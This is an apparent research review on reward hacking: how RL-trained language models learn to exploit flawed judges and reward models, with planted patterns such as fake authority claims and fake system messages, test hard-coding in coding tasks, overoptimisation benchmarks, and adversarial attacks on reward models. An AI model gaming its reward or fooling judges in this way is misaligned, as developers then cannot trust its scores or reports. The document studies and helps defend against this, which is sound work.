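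Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs. Twenty-four paired each of four judges with each of three starting policies, on both hard and easy problems. Nine paired three other judges with the same policies on hard problems only, to test whether the findings held for new judges. The last three runs were controls without planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once its exploitation rate stayed at least five percentage points above its starting level for two checks in a row, ten steps apart.

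### Which pattern came first

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The table compares four scores available before training. The last column covers the 24 runs with the first four judges.

| Score | Runs in which the top-scoring pattern came first | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
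| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern from these runs has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. When the researchers used judge accuracy as the score, they assumed that a less accurate judge would be easier to exploit, and the result was worse than guessing.

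In five of the 12 runs, the pattern that came first had the highest product of false-acceptance rate and propensity, but not the highest value of either.

The false-acceptance rate does much better in the last column than in the middle one because a score can do well there just by ruling out patterns that the policy doesn't exploit. The policy exploited only nine of the 336 combinations of run and pattern in the 24 runs. Many patterns have a false-acceptance rate at or near zero, so the rate alone correctly rules out most combinations and achieves a high AUROC. To predict which pattern the policy will exploit first, a score must rank the few patterns that the judge often accepts, and their propensities can differ more than their false-acceptance rates do. The false-acceptance rate is therefore useful for listing the flaws that a policy might exploit, but it is a poor predictor of which one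 the policy will exploit first.

The three new judges gave similar results. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all five runs with exploitation, while the pattern with the highest false-acceptance rate came first in three of them. The AUROC was 0.995 for exposure and 0.979 for false-acceptance rate, a difference that could be due to chance.

Exposure also helped predict whether the policy would exploit anything within 300 steps. In the first 24 runs, no policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. With the new judges, this threshold was right in eight of nine runs. The threshold would presumably be lower in a longer run, because the policy would have more time to collect rewards from a rare pattern.

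### Predictions made before training

Patterns with higher exposure also took hold sooner. If x is a pattern's exposure, the first exploitation in the main runs began at roughly step

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

By this formula, pattern A would take hold at about step 52 and pattern B at about step 410, after the end of a 300-step run. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold. The actual number of rewards ranged from 234 to 804, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of the step.

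They then recorded predictions for six new runs, each with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one pattern and one of exposure's two factors predicted it would exploit the other. The table gives propensity, false-acceptance rate and exposure, in that order, for one of the two runs for each pair.

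| Judge | Exploited first | Other planted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority: 2.1%, 61%, 3.3 | Empty explanation: 0.6%, 90%, 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Opening brace: 2.5%, 69%, 4.3 | "Thought process:": 0.7%, 86%, 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty explanation: 1.4%, 90%, 3.2 | Text posing as a system message: 1.9%, 30%, 1.4 |

The policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first in all six runs. The false-acceptance rate alone would have given the wrong prediction for the first two pairs, and propensity alone for the third. Exploitation always began within the predicted range of steps, but the ranges were wide. For the first run in the table, the range was 44 to 153 steps and exploitation began at step 60. Exploitation began sooner than the central prediction in all six runs, by roughly a third.

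These were fairly easy cases to predict from exposure. The study required the top pattern's exposure to be at least 1.3 times the runner-up's, and it dropped another pair because the measurements were too close for a reliable prediction. The results don't show that exposure can predict which pattern a policy will exploit when the top two have similar exposure.

A developer who finds a flaw may block it with a rule. To simulate this, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with one pattern always rejected. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-acceptance rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited first, and it found another only 10 and 20 steps later than it had found the original one. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of the four runs,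 while the false-acceptance rate predicted it in none.

### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it does not predict what happens after the first exploit has spread. In one run with Qwen2.5-7B, the opening brace took hold at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced the brace, although its exposure before training was a third as high.

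Under GRPO, a pattern spreads when the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. At the start of that run, the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers, so both patterns had a large advantage and the more common one spread first. Once most answers in the group were braces, the average acceptance rate was close to 69%, the rate for braces, and a pattern that the judge accepted 86% of the time could still spread.

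In all six runs where a later pattern took over, including main and blocked runs, that pattern had the higher false-acceptance rate. But a higher rate did not guarantee a takeover. In one run, the pattern with the higher rate disappeared from the policy's answers before it could take over, and the first pattern kept its lead.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. The original policy solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. In both sets, the judges accepted 14.7% of the answers that matched a pattern, so they weren't more lenient on the hard problems.

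The difference comes from how GRPO calculates an advantage. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

At the start of training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, where many correct answers received the same reward.

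The formula covers only accepted answers, but a pattern also loses ground whenever the judge rejects it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated a second score, expected advantage:

$$p \times \frac{\text{FAR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Here q₀ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. The score is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. The table shows the score for the two invented patterns, with q₀ at 21% for hard problems and 64% for easy ones.

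| Pattern | Exposure | Expected advantage, hard | Expected advantage, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1 | 0.028 | −0.012 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Pattern A has the same exposure in both cases, but on easy problems training would make it rarer, because an ordinary answer is more likely to earn the reward.

Expected advantage predicted which pattern came first as well as exposure did, and it raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by giving lower scores to patterns on easy problems. This analysis was secondary to the study's five main tests. Expected advantage also helps explain the failed prediction in the blocking experiment. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's starting answers 26% of the time, so the policy had little to gain by adopting the pattern. But expected advantage also mispredicted that run, because it ranked a third pattern first.

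The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of two sources. The gap in acceptance rates remained among problems from one source, but the researchers did not train on a single-source set, so something other than difficulty may have contributed.

Easy tasks don't always protect a judge. In Prime Intellect's blog post *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short texts under rules such as "no commas", and a hidden part of the reward went to any text containing the word "silver". When the visible task was nearly impossible, half the texts contained the word by step 38. This took 47 steps when the task was so easy that the model already got full marks, and 58 and 77 steps on two tasks of moderate difficulty.

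The two results probably differ because of how the rewards combine. In the maths experiment, a correct answer earned the same reward as a successful exploit, and correct answers were common, so the policy could often earn that reward without the exploit. The word "silver" earned a bonus on top of the task reward. Once every text got full marks for the task, only the word could make one text score higher than another.

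### How far the maths result reaches

The evidence for exposure comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters and 14 patterns that researchers already knew. A larger policy might find a pattern nobody has thought of, so nobody could have calculated its exposure.

The 12 correct predictions also aren't fully independent, because the runs began from only three fine-tuned policies. Adding the six two-pattern runs, each with its own starting policy, gives nine policies. Exposure predicted correctly in every relevant run for all nine policies, while propensity alone did so for four and the false-acceptance rate alone for two.

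Planting the patterns made the experiment possible but less realistic. In the main runs, the test strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In the two-pattern runs, they replaced 3% to 3.8%, which is closer to what could plausibly happen by accident, such as when a few bad answers are left in a training set.

One of the five main tests was whether a larger dose led to more exploitation, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Of the 112 combinations of run and pattern at each dose, the policy exploited none at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. These cases involved only four of the 14 patterns, so the test had little power, and its lowest possible p-value was 0.017. The two-pattern runs are better evidence that propensity matters, because in four of them the more common pattern came first despite its lower false-acceptance rate.

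The measurements are least reliable for rare patterns. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 samples, its exposure is probably below 0.2. Such a pattern was safe to ignore in a 300-step run but might not be in a much longer one. Prime Intellect tested rare patterns by rewarding a different word in each run while the model wrote stories about an ancient forest. Every use of the word earned the bonus, so the runs differed only in how often the model used the rewarded word at the start.

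| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

The order matches the initial frequencies exactly, as exposure would predict, but the times vary much less than Lyu and colleagues' formula implies. "Forgotten" was initially 25 times as common as "copper" but reached half of all stories only about four times as fast. These times include each word's spread after training has begun to reinforce it, which may explain part of the gap.

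Prime Intellect concludes that no frequency is low enough to be safe. "Tuesday" appeared in about one story in 640 at first and in 47.7% of stories by step 100, which supports the conclusion down to that starting frequency. All the percentages in the table are multiples of 1 in 640, so the figures for the three rarest words may rest on one, two and three stories. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a pattern that the policy produces once in a million answers.

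Sampling a policy until such a pattern appears would take a lot of compute. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate how often rare coding exploits occur by starting the model off with reasoning that leads towards an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to begin that way. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated a rate of about three in a billion, but the true rate was about three in 10,000. The method missed most early exploits because they followed ordinary reasoning that never mentioned cheating.

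The trend in these estimates was more useful. Measured over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated six cases in which a type of exploit later became common from ten in which it didn't. But the models were fine-tuned on examples, not trained by reinforcement learning. EleutherAI also considers the test too easy because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that were not.

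### Biases planted in rubric judges

A pattern can also spread because it tends to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL to study this (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). One judge scores an answer by a rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The first judge's score alone shows whether the answers are improving by that judge's standards.

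They trained Qwen3-4B with one of four features at a time, on instruction following and on medical questions. They calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps of each run, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a bad answer does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
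|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medicine | Polite closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features with a higher odds ratio generally took hold sooner, with a rank correlation of about −0.83 over the six runs. Wang and colleagues' explanation, which resembles Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage, is that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it. Exposure doesn't account for this effect, but the omission mattered less in the maths experiment because the planted strings contained no real work and so were never correct.

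The odds ratio uses data from the training run itself, so it isn't a prediction made before training. The policy began exploiting the polite closing phrases at step 68, only eight steps after the measurement period ended.

The policy never exploited the other two combinations, which were polite phrases in instruction following and the fixed format in medicine. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to discover in time, which would mean that their exposure was low.

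The fixed format also spread unusually slowly in the run where the policy did exploit it. Qwen3-4B succeeded in using it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A policy may therefore discover a flaw and still take a long time to exploit it consistently.

### Coding and natural flaws

Lyu and colleagues cite CATCH (2026), a coding test environment with deliberate loopholes, as evidence that a model's initial propensity to cheat and the difficulty of earning reward honestly both affect when cheating emerges. This fits their own findings in maths.

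*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that initial propensity alone can be misleading in coding. It recorded 325 training runs in which solving a problem or successfully cheating its tests always earned full marks, so the initial frequency of successful cheating was in effect its exposure. Yet one starting policy that cheated more often than another before training took longer to reach cheating in half its answers. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem also changed the timing.

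This doesn't contradict the maths result, because Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within a single run, where all of these conditions are the same. Some of the details fit their account. More answers per problem could make cheating start earlier, as expected if a pattern needs a certain number of rewards. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier cheating than many other orders did, possibly because it left the hard problems, where correct answers are rare, for later.

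Another finding by Deng and colleagues is harder to reconcile with exposure. In one set of runs, a program earned full marks if it passed a few visible example tests. Before training, most programs that passed only these tests were honest but wrong attempts, and programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer. The hard-coded programs eventually dominated. As in Zhang's study of weak tests, each mistake probably helped on only one problem, whereas hard-coding works on all of them. Exposure is therefore a better guide when calculated for a habit that works across problems than for all accepted errors together.

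Deng and colleagues built a simulator of how rewarding one answer changes the policy's behaviour on other problems. They fitted it to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted when a 4-billion-parameter model would reach the halfway point under eight new training set-ups. The typical error was 11.3%. Using five real runs of a set-up to predict another five gave an error of 23.5%, so chance has a large effect on the timing even when nothing else changes. Unlike exposure, the simulator needs earlier runs on the same set of problems.

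With more effort, developers can also look for warning signs during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) regularly probed a coding policy and found that the probe scores rose about 40 steps before the rate of cheating did. The scores predicted when cheating would start and how common it would become, but not which flaw the policy would exploit first.

A policy may exploit several flaws without relying mainly on one. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which rubric judges wrongly gave credit into three kinds: giving credit when only part of a criterion was met (36.0%), treating something unstated as if the answer had stated it (34.6%), and matching too loosely (29.4%). These proportions hardly changed during training. The policy trained against the weaker judge earned more and more undeserved credit without concentrating on one kind of error.

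In that study, a simple error rate did help compare judges. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B gave credit against the panel's majority on 4.8% of all criteria in medicine and 5.5% in science, while GPT-4o-mini did so on 10.3% and 19.8%. The share of new credits that the panel rejected during training followed the same order. Four runs are not much evidence, but they suggest that error rates can show which judge a policy will exploit more, even when no single pattern stands out.

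### The untested measures

No published study seems to have tested score inflation, swap consistency or the cross-judge transfer rate the way Lyu and colleagues tested the false-acceptance rate. The closest is *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which compares three properties of judges (accuracy, stability, and agreement between their critiques and verdicts) with their usefulness in training. It measures usefulness by how well a judge's rewards distinguish answers and how well the trained policies perform, not by which flaws the policies exploit.

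A single swap-consistency figure for the whole judge can't rank the judge's flaws, so it can't predict which one a policy will exploit first. A developer would have to measure swap consistency separately for each pattern. The transfer rate measures whether a second judge shares a weakness, which has no direct effect on what a policy learns from the first judge.

Score inflation is more promising for judges that give numerical scores, because researchers can measure it for each pattern. By analogy with expected advantage, they could multiply a pattern's propensity by the number of standard deviations its average score lies above the average of the policy's other answers. A pattern that raises a terrible answer from 1 to 4 would then rank low if ordinary answers score 6.

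## Which test scores of a reward model predict over-optimisation?

Developers can use exposure to rank only the flaws they already know about. A developer choosing a reward model for open-ended answers usually has the model's benchmark scores but no list of its flaws. These scores would be more useful if they predicted over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls.

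*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's scores, while true quality improves only for a while and then often declines. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### The gold-model experiment

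Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model defines quality in this experiment, a rise in the proxy's score without a rise in the gold score is over-optimisation.

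They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting policy. For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. These formulas fitted the rise R in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gold score under best-of-N selection peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers to choose from, with a gain of 1. Choosing from about 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and reduces the gain to 0.75, even though the chosen answers have higher proxy scores.

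Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula using N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced over-optimisation. Policy size mattered little, since the gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers also suspected that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whether the loss came from a larger model or from more data, but they found only weak evidence for this.

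These models are all long out of date, but later studies still use the design. Its main weakness is that the gold model is used in place of human raters and, like any held-out judge, may share flaws with the model being tested.

### Pairwise accuracy

Most benchmarks report a reward model's ranking accuracy on pairs of answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether this accuracy predicts policy regret, the quality a policy loses by training against a proxy instead of the gold model. They trained ten reward models on the same data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies.

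They estimated regret from the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here J is the average gold score, π₀ is the starting policy, and the other two policies were trained with identical settings, one against the proxy and one against the gold model. If the score starts at 2 and reaches 5 with the proxy but 8 with the gold model, the proxy-trained policy has achieved half the improvement of the gold-trained one.

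Accuracy's rank correlation with this share was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. Wen and colleagues call the link weak. That seems harsh for these figures, but proxies with similar accuracy did produce quite different policies. The ten reward models differed only in the number of random labelling errors in their training data, so accuracy may be a worse guide to ready-made reward models, which can differ in their systematic flaws.

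A simple model shows what accuracy can capture. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions. Some of the answers with the highest proxy scores then owe their position to lucky noise, an effect known as regressional Goodhart after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Wen and colleagues calculated the relationship numerically, and it simplifies to

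$$\text{real share of a rise in proxy score} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

where a is the accuracy. At 75% accuracy, half of any rise in the proxy's score is real, and at 90% accuracy about nine tenths is. But under these assumptions true quality never falls, however hard the policy optimises.

The falls therefore need another explanation. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length after it stops helping. An accuracy test on ordinary answers can't reveal this. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, proxies of similar accuracy caused almost no decline under one gold model and a clear decline under another.

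*R-Align* (2026) found a sharper contrast between two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Each supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Similar benchmark scores therefore don't rule out such failures, though one pair of judges can't show how common they are.

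Accuracy also treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some mistakes are harmless or even help training, and proposes "harm-aware" versions of accuracy that account for this. These usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Many metrics, nine training runs

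In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared reward models' test scores with human opinions of the language models trained using them. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 12 metrics covering 12 domains. They used nine leading reward models to choose preferred and rejected answers to 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

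Plain accuracy on pairs labelled by people was the best predictor, and the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with the human scores. Metrics that compared whole rankings of models had almost no predictive value. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the human scores. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original Llama model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

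A reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics, so the best one probably looks better than it is. A more basic problem is that they trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. The reward model never scored new answers from the policy during training, so there was little chance for the policy to find and reinforce an exploit. The study is therefore better evidence about which reward models pick good training data than about which ones resist over-optimisation. They acknowledge that other metrics may matter more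 for methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation.

### A good score and the wrong lineage

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-N selection and PPO with the same benchmark. In most of its tasks, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. For best-of-N, 113 reward models each chose from 16 answers to each prompt in seven other benchmarks. The average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. This is much stronger evidence than the nine DPO runs because it covers so many reward models.

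The benchmark predicted PPO results less well. In 17 sets of training runs, it identified the worst reward models, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some top-scoring reward models did worse because of the model they were trained from. The policy was a version of Tulu 3, and reward models trained from Llama Instruct gave significantly worse results with it, even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model. A weaker KL penalty did not remove the gap. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt performance.

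Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model rather than simply download the high-scoring model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised answers, reports that its scores correlate significantly better with both best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks, but a developer with a different policy would still need to check whether the reward model and the policy share a starting model.

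The PPO scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so a policy that peaked and then collapsed would get the same score as one that held the same peak. The results show how lineage affects the quality a policy can reach, but not whether it affects how far the policy declines afterwards.

### Reward variance

A reward model that gave every answer the same score would never cause over-optimisation, but the policy would learn nothing from it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) therefore recommends that benchmark designers use the degree of over-optimisation as a tool, not as the end goal.

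Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how strongly a reward model separates a policy's answers. For a prompt x, the reward variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\right)^2\right]$$

where r̄(x) is the average reward of the policy's answers to x. If V is the average variance over the training prompts, they prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Accuracy doesn't enter into it, because a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give them all nearly the same score.

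The researchers tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth, artificial reward model kept the gold model's ranking but moved the scores closer together. The table shows four of the six, after the researchers put their scores on a common scale.

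| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in the gold score. Accuracy on both kinds of answer had a correlation of −0.40, largely because the artificial model was perfectly accurate but raised the gold score very slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Early in training, the gold score rose faster when training against one proxy than when training against the gold model, but Razin and colleagues note that long training against a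 proxy can make the gold score level off sooner or fall.

High reward variance makes the learned reward rise faster during training, whether or not the reward model is accurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own reward rose the most. It was also inaccurate, so this rise did not bring the best gold score. Variance therefore helps predict how fast the learned reward will rise, while accuracy helps predict how much of that rise will carry over to the gold score. The best of the four reward models also changed from one policy to another, so a single leaderboard score cannot show which is best for every policy.

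Squeezed scores may have less effect with GRPO, which stretches them out again by dividing by each group's standard deviation. The main experiment used RLOO, which does not do this.

Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own answers tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing accuracy on answers from the model they were going to train. The results may differ because Wen's reward models were trained with random label errors, which probably lower accuracy on all models' answers, whereas Razin's were trained on other models' answers, which probably lowers accuracy mainly on the policy's own.

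### Why best-of-N and reinforcement learning differ

Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking of the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, as Razin and colleagues point out. This holds even if the scores differ by only a thousandth of a point. In reinforcement learning, the size of the differences can also matter, because it affects how quickly the policy changes.

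Best-of-N also doesn't change the policy. If an exploitable pattern appears in one answer in 10,000, a set of 16 answers contains it for only about one prompt in 600, and choosing it doesn't make it more common. In a training run of 76,800 answers, the pattern would appear about eight times even at its initial rate, and each reward would make it more frequent. An accuracy test on the starting policy's answers therefore covers most of what best-of-16 chooses from, but not the answers a policy may write after thousands of updates.

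The most useful test pairs also differ between best-of-N and PPO. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by gold score and measured accuracy on pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones was the better predictor for best-of-N, while accuracy at telling very good answers from middling ones was better for PPO, presumably because training had moved the policy's answers further up the ranking.

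The reward model's errors may still be much the same under best-of-N and reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods' curves looked alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher gold score. A very large N can also cause over-optimisation, so an accuracy score that works for the best of 16 may not work for the best of 10,000.

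### Searching for the answers that benchmarks lack

An attack can find high-scoring bad answers before a policy does, so its success rate might reveal weaknesses that accuracy misses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-RM, which trains a separate policy to find answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly.

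An attack meets their standard criterion if the target prefers one answer and the gold model prefers the other. This can happen by chance when the answers are similar. Their strict criterion requires the target to score the attacked answer above the average for ordinary answers and the gold model to score it nearly two standard deviations below. The table gives the success rates on 128 new prompts.

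| Attack | Standard criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Policy trained three times too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |

The third attack is ordinary over-optimisation, in which the policy is trained for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Most of its answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM's 100% success rate therefore shows that terrible answers can get high scores, but it greatly overstates how often a normal policy would produce them in a run of that length.

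Adv-RM also succeeded against three leading public reward models. In samples of 50 per method, human annotators confirmed 100% of the attacks on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. With Llama 405B as the judge, the rate for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward was only 24%, perhaps because the attacks fooled the judge too. Each reward model had its own weakness, such as overrating answers that repeated the prompt or lacked punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly for the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

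The researchers then added about 1,000 of the bad answers to a reward model's training data as rejected examples, retrained it, and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Model judges rated policies trained with the hardened reward model better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with the standard one. The RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so accuracy barely reflected the difference. In the experiment with a gold model, hardening raised peak quality only slightly and mostly reduced the later decline. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training.

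### Hardening against several attacks

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied reward models together with the models that rank passages in search engines. Both score texts, so an attack on either succeeds if a bad text outscores a good one. For reward models, three attacks edited a rejected answer until it outscored the preferred answer or the search ended after 512 steps. A fourth inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted as successful if the score rose at all.

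They hardened a reward model by training it with several kinds of attack and with small changes to its internal word representations. The table shows success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Attack | Standard reward model | Hardened reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Word swaps guided by the model's parameters | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
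| Plausible word swaps from another language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

In the third row, the success rate hardly changes, but the attack needs 70% more steps. When the search is this long, the effort an attack takes can be more informative to developers than whether it eventually succeeds. Hardening against one kind of attack often gave poor protection against another, especially when one kind edited words and the other inserted text. A low success rate for one familiar attack is therefore weak evidence that a policy won't find a different one.

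Tamber and colleagues also trained policies with standard and hardened reward models. The policies trained with hardened models generally moved less from their starting point, and an LLM judge preferred their answers. At 8 billion parameters and with moderate hardening, these policies won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6% under one KL penalty, and won 46.1% and lost 39.9% under a stronger one. Both advantages are small but statistically significant. Wu and colleagues similarly report that their robust reward models led to better answers than a standard one in up to 59% of cases.

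A policy can move less because it learns less, so the smaller movement alone doesn't prove that the policy exploited the reward model less. The judge preferred the policy's answers, which makes it less likely that the policy just learned less, although the judge may have blind spots. The judge also preferred answers from policies trained on the most strongly hardened reward model, even though that model had a higher loss on ordinary comparisons than the standard one. A developer who chose between the two by loss alone would therefore have picked the worse reward model.

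These three studies of hardening don't show that attack success rates can rank ready-made reward models. Each compares a standard reward model with a hardened version, and hardening may change more than resistance to attack. To test whether attack success rates predict over-optimisation, researchers would have to attack many independently built reward models, train policies against each, and continue training after the policies' true quality peaks. They would also need an attack that doesn't succeed almost every time, because success rates near 100% barely distinguish the models.

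## How should the attacker's budget be counted and reported?

An attack success rate means little unless researchers also report the attacker's budget, because even a rate near 100% may only reflect a very large budget. Tamber and colleagues raised their success rate against a hardened search model from 9% to 78% by allowing 16 times as many candidate edits.

### The parts of a budget

| Part | What to count |
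|---|---|
| Queries to the judge | Every score or verdict the attacker obtains |
| Candidates | Every altered answer the attacker produces, whether or not the judge sees it |
| Computation | Model runs, hours or arithmetic operations |
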